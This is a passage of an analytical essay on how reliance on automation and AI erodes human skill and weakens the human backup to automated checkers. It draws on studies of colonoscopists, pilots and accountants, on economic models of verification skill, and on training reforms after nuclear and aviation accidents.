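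Workload is another possible explanation, since busier doctors may look less carefully. The 648 later procedures are only the unassisted ones, and the centres were also doing assisted colonoscopies at the time. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the centres assigned procedures to the two groups at random. If about half went to each, the total in the second period was around 1,300, against 795 in the first. But the number of procedures in a study can grow without any doctor being busier, so this is only a suspicion.

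The results with AI make the decline harder to interpret. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports a detection rate of 25.3 percent in AI-assisted procedures. That is higher than the 22.4 percent without AI in the same months, but lower than the same doctors' rate before they had any AI. Randomised trials had led people to expect AI to raise detection. The doctors' skill may have declined so far that AI made up only half of the loss. Or something unrelated to AI may have reduced detection in both groups, in which case the six-point fall overstates the harm.

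In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk replied that the fall was real because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. This is evidence against one bad centre or a few careless people having caused it, but weaker evidence against the objections about season and workload, which could have affected everybody at once.

The two researchers described the result as a change in behaviour. In a comment published alongside the study and quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London went further and called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The data don't settle which description is right. Centrum.cz reports Romańczyk as saying that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, and they did not test whether the decline was reversible. Three months of part-time use seems a short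 time for a doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like. A habit of looking less carefully fits the data at least as well, though the harm to a patient whose adenoma is missed is the same either way.

In June 2026 Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Lenharo that more studies were still needed to confirm the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* is a prospective trial of the same question. It includes doctors with different levels of experience, which matters because the Polish doctors were all veterans. It measures how many colonoscopies find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which Norway's national registry uses as a substitute for adenoma detection, so its figures can't be compared directly with the Polish ones. It tests the general idea more than it repeats the Polish measurement.

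### Flying by hand and thinking by hand

A job usually involves several skills, and they may fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots used on routine and unusual flights, graded their flying, and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

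The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments properly, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, they had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding on the next navigational step. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures.

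Bainbridge expected both manual and cognitive skills to decline, but this evidence suggests that manual skills hold up better. Catching slow errors depends more on cognitive skills. The officers of the Royal Majesty could steer well, but they needed to realise that the GPS had failed and work out the ship's position without it.

The pilots who did worse on these cognitive tasks also tended to think more often about unrelated things while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may retain such skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the machine. That is plausible, but the link is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots who were weaker at navigation might also find it harder to keep their minds on it. The study also compares one kind of skill with another and has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much each had lost, or whether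 some had never been good at navigating without a map.

### The accountants who lost their software

Organisations seldom switch off automation that works, so researchers rarely see what people can do without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found an exception while interviewing staff at a Finnish firm of nearly 1,000 employees about automation in general. They described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm, which they call AccComp, did accounting for other companies, including fixed-asset accounting, which records how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value.

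In Finland, a company may write off one amount in its accounts and claim another for tax. If it writes 10,000 euros off a machine in the accounts but claims only 6,000 for tax, it can claim the other 4,000 in a later year, and an accountant must keep a record of it. If nobody does, the gap between the two sets of figures grows a little each year, and its source becomes hard to trace.

AccComp's software did all this. The accountant entered an asset's cost and depreciation method. The software calculated the figures for both purposes, allocated the difference, and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant recalled copying and pasting into her replies. The 2023 paper dates the software's introduction to 2008, which gives seven years of use,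 while the 2018 paper reports more than a decade.

In 2015 the managers withdrew the software, along with other smaller systems, because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole firm. The software had not failed or become too expensive, and they didn't fully realise how much of the work it had been doing. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel. The employee who had been responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to colleagues disliked the decision and soon left.

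The remaining accountants were unsure how to do the work, and did not know that some of it needed doing. Nobody allocated the depreciation differences, because nobody had known that the old software did it. When the firm was planning the new system, the accountants had been unable to say exactly which functions they needed. They had heard that it would leave out a "luxury feature", and later discovered that this was the allocation function. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the software's report.

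The missing allocations were a slow, low-visibility error, this time made by people. The new system raised no alarm, and the balance sheets looked normal until the tax office and clients asked why the figures did not match. According to the 2023 paper, this happened some months after the change. In the 2018 paper, an accountant says they noticed only after a year, and by the end two years of allocations were missing. AccComp had to hire the old software's vendor to trace the differences and correct the reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. Clients asked how they could trust its figures.

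Reduced effort cannot explain this. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports and had angry clients, so they had strong reasons to try, and they still could not do the work. They lacked the skills for different reasons. One had done fixed-asset accounting by hand before the software and had forgotten parts of it. The other, according to the 2018 paper, had not done the work before and never had the manual skills. The 2023 paper describes her as having experience of standard cases and uses "skill erosion" for both accountants, extending the term to skills that fail to develop. That wording hides a difference that would matter to a manager, since only the first accountant could be expected to remember anything with a little practice.

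To recover their skills, the team reconstructed how the old program had reached its figures, using past client records they could still view offline and its report forms, which they copied into Excel. They also read its manual and the tax rules, consulted other departments, and wrote instructions for the cases they had solved. The firm ran workshops and sent them on courses at the chamber of commerce. Managers made this training compulsory, though it had been optional when the software was in use. By mid-2017, about two years after the software was withdrawn, the team's skills were clearly improving. The firm later added some automation to the new system, and the team leader stopped answering every question so that the others would have to know the work themselves.

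### How reliance led to lost skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) explain the case with a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing raises or lowers another. The diagram begins with a burdensome task. People can make the task easier by practicing it attentively until they are quick, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. AccComp chose the software, which was a reasonable decision.

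The accountants at AccComp came to depend on the software because it was reliable, and then they stopped worrying about it. When asked whether this had been dangerous, one said it hadn't, because the software worked. This is the same complacency seen in laboratory experiments, but it developed over years rather than minutes and affected more than monitoring.

The accountants first lost their awareness of what the software was doing. They saw little practical value in the function that explained its calculations and rarely opened it. They also stopped maintaining their own competence. One recalled tuning out during training sessions on changes in the law, since the software would incorporate the changes anyway. And they stopped checking the output, sending reports to the tax office largely as the software produced them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the combination of awareness, competence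 maintenance and checking "mindful conduction", which roughly means paying attention to the work while doing it.

Without that attention, the accountants forgot what they had known and did not learn what had changed. The task became harder for them to do by hand, which gave them more reason to depend on the software:

more reliance → more complacency → less attention to the work → less skill → harder task → more reliance

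In two of these five links, an increase in one factor lowers the next: complacency lowers attention, and skill makes the task less difficult. These two reversals cancel out, so an increase in reliance leads to a further increase through the loop.

A second feedback loop involves the organisation. Relying on the software saved time and the firm got more done, so its managers saw no problem to solve. They encouraged most accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and never tested their skills in fixed-asset work. With less pressure to keep up, the accountants paid even less attention. The team leader said afterwards that the firm had not recognised that it could lose skill, because all was well as long as it had the software.

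The vendor had designed its explanations and training to keep users informed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that these features also encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could get an explanation if they ever needed one. Adding an explanation function therefore does not necessarily help users keep their skills, and may give them another reason to relax.

The link in the loop from declining skill to a harder task, and so to more reliance on the software, needs qualification. While the software was running, the accountants found the task easier than ever. Their loss of skill would have made it harder only if they had tried to work by hand, and nobody did. This link therefore seems to explain why people would resist returning to manual work better than it explains why they came to rely on the software. It also helps to explain why nobody noticed the loss, since the added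 difficulty was the only consequence that would have revealed it, and that could not occur until the software was gone.

The evidence for the loop is 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The interviewees were mostly recalling past years, and no one had measured skills before, during or after the loss. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that they cannot say exactly when the skills were lost. The case establishes quite firmly that the accountants could not do the work in 2015, but the order of the steps that led there is a reconstruction.

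### Learning that does not happen

Never-skilling is easier to test in experiments than deskilling, because researchers do not have to wait for anyone to forget. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial from Anthropic. Lenharo reports that they gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. Everyone then took a quiz on what the task had taught them. The engineers with AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill they would need to oversee an AI that writes it.

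The engineers were learning a software library that was new to them, as Centrum.cz notes. Those who used AI had no earlier knowledge of it to lose, so their lower scores mean that they learned less from this one task. The trial does not show that they would never learn the library, nor does it show whether experienced programmers forget what they know. To measure forgetting, a researcher would need to take engineers who already knew the library, test them without AI, give half of them an assistant for some months, and then test everyone again.

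How people use the assistant may matter. Engineers who asked it for explanations reportedly understood more than those who mostly accepted its code. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or able to begin with. The random assignment therefore does not support this comparison the way it supports the difference between 50 and 67 percent.

The engineers with AI could have asked it to explain every line, and most overseers could likewise check more than they do. It is uncertain whether extra checking would preserve their skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a model in which people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, but it assumes that a correct explanation from an independent source follows every attempt. The model does not cover practice without correct feedback or what happens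 to skills people already have. The results come from simulations and do not show that real people learn this way.

Overseers often work without that feedback. Before AccComp had its software, the tax office routinely sent questions, and the accountants learned from each one about something they had got wrong or left unclear. The software made so few mistakes that the questions almost stopped. Even an accountant who had kept checking every report would have had little outside evidence of whether their reasoning was sound.

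## Why better automation can weaken the human backup

AccComp's managers did not know how much skill their firm was losing, but better-informed managers may also let skill decline. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, managers know how quickly expertise fades, how often the automated checker fails and what each missed error costs, and the organisation pays for all the harm itself. The organisation may still let its verification capacity (people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check) fall close to nothing, because on average the skill costs more to keep than it saves.

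### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose reviewers examine 100 faulty software changes and 100 sound ones. Their hit rate is the share of the faulty changes they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of the sound ones they flag. The hit rate means little alone, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a standard statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d prime"):

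d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound work at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and flags 5 percent of the sound work has a d′ of z(50%) − z(5%) = 1.645. If an automated checker helps that reviewer catch 91.1 percent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, d′ rises to 2.993.

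In Gan and Gan's model, independent sources of evidence add up once d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's evidence

The baseline is what people without the relevant training could detect. In the model, it is 0.25 for the reviewers above. Their skill adds 2.46, for a total of 2.71 without the checker. The checker adds another 6.25, for a total of 8.96.

### What a better checker does to the value of skill

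Suppose the managers can pay for training that adds one more unit of skill. The training would raise detection from 50 to 61 percent without a checker, from 91.1 to 93.5 percent with the checker just described, and from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a checker that supplies 16 units of evidence. It costs the same in all three cases, but a better checker leaves fewer errors for human skill to catch, so at some point the extra training is worth less than it costs. Skill is still useful when the checker is down, but the managers weigh that benefit by how often this happens, which is a minority of the time.

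This reasoning can fail when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and the checker is weak. Under a strict limit, reviewers can flag only work that looks highly suspicious, but most errors don't look that suspicious. At a limit of 1 percent, raising total evidence from 1 to 2 units raises detection by 8.9 points, from 9.2 to 18.1 percent. The next unit raises it by 9.5 points, to 27.6 percent. If a weak checker supplied the first extra unit, the human's skill would supply the next one and be slightly more valuable. Gan and Gan prove that this can't happen if the false-alarm limit is between about 2.3 and 50 percent, or if the checker catches at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence.

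Those proofs assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence that can be added together. But some tools produce material that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could make expertise more valuable. An organisation could test for this by comparing how much the tool raises d′² for skilled and unskilled reviewers. If skilled reviewers gain more, better checking may not reduce the case for training.

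### One organisation with three checkers

To quantify the decline, Gan and Gan simulated an organisation with each of three checkers, whose own d′² is 2.25, 6.25 or 16. The checker works 80 percent of the time. The probabilities they chose make working spells last about 33 periods on average and interruptions about eight. The organisation loses 15 percent of its skill each period and can replace it by training people or having them do some routine work by hand. It keeps the amount of skill that minimises the total cost of practice, training and harm.

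The table shows the organisation after a long period with a working checker and then during an interruption. The false-alarm rate is always 5 percent.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
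| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan simulated these outcomes using parameters they chose for illustration. The results show that a well-informed organisation could behave this way, but they don't estimate how far detection would fall in a real one. The decline in unaided detection among Polish colonoscopists fits the pattern, but that study could not isolate the cause.

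With the strongest checker, people miss 0.7 percent of errors while it works and 78.5 percent when it first fails. People with no relevant training would miss 87.4 percent. The organisation still does some training, because the first units cost little, but it has given up practice entirely. This choice is defensible because, over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses more errors, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

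The gap between the strongest and weakest checkers shrinks from more than 53 points to about 6 in ten periods, but the simulation assumes that new training takes effect after a single period and that everyone knows the checker has failed. If it failed silently, managers would keep buying the small amount of training that suits a working checker. The organisation's skill would not improve, and detection would remain near 21.5 percent until somebody noticed the failure.

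### How much skill to hold in advance

Training usually takes longer than one period to help. Gan and Gan therefore work out how much skill an organisation needs when an interruption begins. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill to meet its detection target, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and can get no benefit from new training until four periods after the interruption starts. If it begins with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, and misses its target in all of them. To have 1 unit left in the last of those periods, it must begin with:

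1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The organisation therefore needs about 37 percent more skill than the target requires. It needs a smaller reserve if people are already in training. If a group due to qualify after one period will add 0.2 units, a starting stock of about 1.15 is enough. Manual checking during the interruption may also keep skills up, but this calculation does not include that effect.

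The target itself comes from the formula for d′. To detect 90 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate without the checker, reviewers need:

d′ = z(90%) − z(5%) = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.926

Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves 8.31 units of skill. The organisation with the middle checker holds 2.46 units, so it would need about 3.4 times what it has. If it also lost 10 percent of its skill each period and had to wait four periods for new training, it would need 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4 units, on the day the checker failed.

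Even an organisation that tests its reviewers could miss the start of a decline. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. If the organisation with the middle checker stopped all practice and training, its reviewers' d′² would fall by only 0.37 in one period, too little for such a test to reliably distinguish from chance.

### Low average cost or a guaranteed minimum

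An organisation that minimises expected cost weights each possible loss by its probability. If interruptions become half as likely, the errors missed during them count half as much, so it makes sense to keep less skill. A guaranteed minimum, such as always being able to detect at least half of the errors without the checker, does not fall as interruptions become rarer.

Gan and Gan calculate what this 50 percent minimum would cost. Without it, the organisation's cost per period, in the model's arbitrary units, is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the strongest. The minimum adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strongest, it adds 0.106, or about 15 percent, bringing the total to 0.807, still well below the cost with the middle checker. In this example, the organisation could have the best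 checker and a backup that catches half of the errors, but it would have to accept the extra cost deliberately, because minimising cost would not produce that backup.

Managers can also set a minimum without knowing how often the checker will fail, which a short operating history may not reveal. Expected-cost calculations are especially unreliable when errors and interruptions have a common cause. A system change could disable the checker and introduce faults on the same day, and an attacker could wait for the checker to go down. The simulated organisation assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, so it would have too little skill to handle either event.

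The example so far assumes that the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors, but many organisations pass some of it on to customers, patients or the public. An organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill, compared with 2.46 when it bears all of it, and its detection rate when the checker first fails drops from 50 to 23 percent. If it bore less than about 3.4 percent, it would invest in no skill at all. Stricter liability could correct this, but it would not guarantee a capable backup, because the organisation with the strongest checker has a detection rate of only 21.5 percent even though it bears all the harm.

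Real managers also know much less than those in the model. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a model of how AI changes an organisation's workforce, notes that wage savings appear in a manager's accounts but no account records the cost of lost skill. In its scenarios without apprenticeships, the present value of the savings is more than ten times the measurable part of that cost, so a manager who takes the savings makes no mistake on the available figures. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) considers people who delegate more when the AI appears to outperform them. It finds that a more capable AI can widen the range of starting conditions from which people end up with little skill, because delegation looks beneficial for longer.

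### When people matter only if the AI fails

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, also treat backup skill as an investment but reach a different conclusion about better AI. They separate an AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. A firm chooses how much of the work to route through a person who is currently worse at it than the AI. Involving that person lowers output today but builds skill for later. If the firm eventually leaves the work to the AI whenever it functions, its expected output per task is:

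(1 − π) × AI's capability + π × worker's skill

If the AI fails with probability π, an extra unit of worker skill adds π to expected output, however capable the AI is. A single firm whose workers cannot leave therefore invests less in their skill as the AI becomes more reliable, but a gain in the AI's capability does not change that investment.

In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a checker that performs better when it is working does reduce the value of human skill, because people contribute evidence both when it works and when it fails. Which model fits depends on what the person does while the automation is working. A remote specialist who helps a driverless car only when it meets an ambiguous road resembles the backup worker in Singh and colleagues' model. A reviewer who reads every software change that an automated scanner also checks is closer to the person in Gan and Gan's model.

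Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because failures are one of the occasions on which the worker practises. Singh and colleagues derive the share of the work that must pass through a person for their skill to hold steady:

share = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

In the paper's illustrations, the rate of skill loss (γ) is 0.3 and the rate of learning (φ) is 0.5. With these values, the firm would have to keep people involved in about 57 percent of the work when the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and in about 92 percent when it fails 5 percent of the time. The required share is therefore higher when the AI is more reliable and the firm has less reason to involve people.

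Workers' ability to change jobs may alter this. If workers prefer employers that build their skills, a firm can attract them by keeping them involved. A more capable AI strengthens the firm's incentive to do so because it gives workers more to learn. But workers can take their skills to another firm. In one numerical example, two identical firms diverge until only one trains its workers. The other earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it benefits from that training. Competition could preserve skill across an industry or leave each firm waiting for its rivals to pay for training.

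### When losing skill may be worth it

An organisation can protect itself during an interruption without a reserve of experts. Gan and Gan note that it could run a second checker, delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside expertise. If one of these works in time, they say, it may need few or no skilled people of its own. It can also accept more false alarms. If reviewers flag 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the organisation with the strongest checker detects 50.6 percent of errors when that checker first fails, up from 21.5 percent, with no extra training. However, reviewers also hold back 150 more of every thousand sound changes. For a software team facing a short interruption, that could be a much smaller burden than years of practice.

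Pausing the service or tolerating more false alarms helps only if someone knows that the checker has failed. If a second checker runs all the time, its disagreements with the first could reveal a silent failure. But it needs its own sources of information, because a person and a second AI model that consult the same incorrect reference will miss the same errors.

The cost of motivating people to check an AI also rises as the AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a firm pays reviewers for each item that turns out correct, and checking an item takes a dollar's worth of effort. If the AI gets one item in a hundred wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by at most one percentage point. The firm would have to pay at least $100 an item to make checking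 worthwhile, and at least $1,000 if the AI erred once in a thousand. Rational leaders may therefore rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Some loss of skill can also leave workers more productive for good. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who chooses what share of a worker's job to give to AI, knowing that the worker's skill will fall by the same share in the long run. In the case where AI helps novices and experts equally, and with the values they use for one illustration, a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1 unit per period. If α measures what the AI contributes regardless of the worker's skill, the best share and the resulting long-run output are:

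share given to AI, u = (α − 0.75) ÷ 2

long-run output = 1 + u × (α − 1 − u)

When α is 1, the manager gives the AI an eighth of the work. Output first jumps to about 1.11, then settles at about 0.98 as the worker loses an eighth of their skill. The manager foresees this but still adopts the AI because the early gains outweigh the later loss at the model's discount rate. When α is 1.5, the worker loses three eighths of their skill, but output settles at about 1.05, higher than without AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly finds that workers who plan ahead put in more effort than those who don't, but still reduce it as AI assistance increases.

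Whether the trade is good depends partly on who makes it. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the trade leaves the worker worse off than they would have been without the AI. This can happen when a manager looks ahead a few quarters and the worker has a whole career to consider. In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never stops working, so the gain from 1 to 1.05 leaves out the worker's value as a backup.

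The loss of skill may be smaller than these models assume. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that people working with AI are often more capable than people alone, and weighs the thin field evidence of deskilling against a larger body of evidence from earlier technologies that points the other way. This is a fair reason to measure skills before spending heavily to preserve them, but a weaker reason to assume they will last, since few organisations have checked.

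Accepting some loss of skill is also safer if people can regain it later. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who copy their more successful peers. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, experts take up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, independent work spreads again only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. If relearning is twice as fast, this threshold rises to 0.49, but the speed at which skill eroded does not affect it. A period of low AI prices could therefore lead a profession to rely on AI and keep relying on it after prices recover. Workers in this model change how they work only by copying a peer or, occasionally, at random. They have no employer who could send them on compulsory courses, as AccComp eventually did.

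## Accidents that changed how pilots and reactor operators are trained

Regulators can require organisations to maintain skills even when letting them lapse would save money. Many of today's requirements in nuclear power and aviation followed accidents too destructive to overlook. Some changes fixed equipment, for example by improving an indicator or revising software. Others redesigned oversight by changing how people trained, who stood watch or how examiners tested them. The equipment fixes usually came first, and some training rules took more than a decade.

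### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The crew took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

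The operators had other clues, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, but one more warning was hard to notice in that control room. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators testified that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light for another valve, in the emergency water supply. The leak was therefore a low-visibility error, despite the alarms.

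The emergency cooling system at Three Mile Island started automatically, but the crew misread the signs of a leak and cut the system's flow to a trickle, according to *Operator Licensing History (1954–1994)* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors and their operators. The core partially melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls the accident the most serious at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

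The Kemeny Commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if people had not made mistakes, but it did not attribute the mistakes to an unusually bad crew. The plant's training met the NRC's standard, and its candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations. The commission still found the training inadequate for responding to the accident. High exam scores were apparently a poor indication that a crew could diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

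Regulators had begun to worry about operators' skills well before the accident. Until 1973 operators could renew their licences every two years by showing that they had done their jobs safely. In the late 1960s regulatory staff noticed that newer, larger reactors would run for much longer without stopping, giving operators less practice at start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, a problem Bainbridge would also describe in 1983. From September 1973 operators had to complete a requalification programme or pass another examination to renew their licences. No accident had forced this change, and it did not go far enough. In 1975 Forrest Remick, who had worked as an operator, trainer and examiner, complained that training relied on rote memory and concentrated on passing exams.

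After the accident, the indicator was straightforward to fix, and by July 1979 NRC staff were calling for plants to display the relief valve's position directly. Some changes to oversight also came quickly. In 1979 the NRC told plants to add a shift technical adviser with a degree in engineering or science and special training in accidents. It raised the overall pass mark for new operators' written examinations from 70 to 80 percent, and by mid-1982 it required two senior operators on each shift instead of one. The industry formed its own standards body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by NEI, the industry's trade association.

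Binding rules took much longer. In March 1981 the NRC's commissioners approved a proposal that included compulsory simulator training, but postponed publishing it because they disagreed over whether operators should have college degrees. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the agency to issue regulations or other guidance on training within twelve months. INPO had spent heavily on its own scheme for accrediting training, and in 1984 its retiring president warned that an NRC rule would halt most of that work. The NRC issued a rule on licensing, simulators and requalification in March 1987, eight years after the accident. It dealt with other training through policy statements until 1990, when a federal appeals court ruled that nonmandatory suggestions did not satisfy the 1982 law. The NRC then issued a binding rule in 1993.

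Crews also needed better simulators to practise on. The NRC's *Task I.A.4*, its record of this work, cites studies which found that existing simulators performed acceptably only near normal operating conditions. They were especially weak at modelling mixtures of water and steam, the condition that had confused the crew at Three Mile Island. Analysts estimated that realistic simulators for each site would reduce operator error by 30 percent, at a cost of about $1 billion across 134 reactors. They had no studies linking a simulator's realism to error rates, so the 30 percent figure was mainly engineering judgement. It was a reasonable basis for a decision, but it is not evidence that errors later fell by that much.

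Enforcing requalification was also difficult. In 1983 the NRC's internal auditors reported that the agency had conducted no requalification examinations and had automatically approved renewals to avoid a backlog. In 1987 the commissioners decided that every operator must pass an NRC-run examination during each six-year licence. One shift supervisor said that his examination week was worse than his year in Vietnam. The NRC made the tests less stressful, and in January 1994 it agreed to stop running them for every operator and rely instead on overseeing the companies' own programmes. Its staff argued that when operators failed, the company's programme was often more to blame than the individual.

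### Two stalls in 2009

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose, which can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air 3407, a turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot when it slowed. A rising red marker on the airspeed display showed that it was getting too slow, but neither pilot responded. When the control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall, the captain pulled it back. The aircraft stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. A year later, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain's response to the stall warning was the probable cause and that the crew's failure to monitor airspeed contributed. Because the stall warning had worked, most of the remedy had to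 come from training and supervision.

The crash of Air France 447 involved both an equipment fault and a failure to recover from it. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of the Airbus A330. The airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

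The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and later stopped because the computers rejected readings taken at very low indicated speeds. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so a correct action could have looked like the cause of the problem. French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall. They cited a lack of training in high-altitude manual flying and in handling unreliable airspeed.

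Within about three months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the vulnerable type of probe, but changes to training took longer. In August 2010, after lobbying by families of the Colgan victims, the US Congress passed a law requiring airline first officers to hold the same class of certificate as captains, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. The law also required stall training and gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 14 months to finish a broader rule on crew training. The FAA had proposed that rule on 12 January 2009, a month before the Colgan crash, so the accident sped up work already under way. The final rule came out in November 2013, two years after Congress's deadline, and airlines had until March 2019 to introduce its most demanding simulator exercises.

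Those exercises are directly relevant to both accidents. Pilots must practise recovering from a full stall, flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable, and flying instrument departures and arrivals manually. The 1,500-hour requirement is less relevant to the Colgan crash, since the captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200. The first officer did not yet hold the higher certificate, but the hours requirement alone would not have kept either pilot out of the cockpit. Flying hours may have other benefits, but pilots experience a stall in very few of them.

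### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. The pilots believed that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, was maintaining their speed, but their earlier selections had put it into a mode that would not. The crew reacted too late, although the cockpit display showed the mode and the falling airspeed, and lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low.

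Ong and colleagues cite the Asiana crash as evidence that overreliance on automation persists even in a relatively mature safety system. They date aviation's reforms to the late 1970s and 1980s and say they were established practice by the late 1990s. They say four passengers died, but the NTSB counted three. In 2014 the NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a delayed decision to abandon the landing. It also criticised the automation's complexity and how Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described it. It recommended that Asiana give pilots more opportunities to fly manually.

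The Asiana crash gives limited support to Ong and colleagues' point. It shows that an experienced crew could still misunderstand which task the machine was doing, decades after researchers had described the problem. But it doesn't test the US rule on stall training, which came four months later and applies only to US airlines, while Asiana is South Korean.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The pilots could see that their instruments disagreed and that the aircraft kept pitching down, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the electric trim, the system through which MCAS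 moved the tail. Indonesian investigators later cited the software's dependence on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual directing pilots to an existing procedure for runaway trim. It did not ground the aircraft or require simulator training. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft continued to fly while Boeing revised the software. The first response therefore relied heavily on pilots to catch the software's errors, with little more than written instructions to prepare them.

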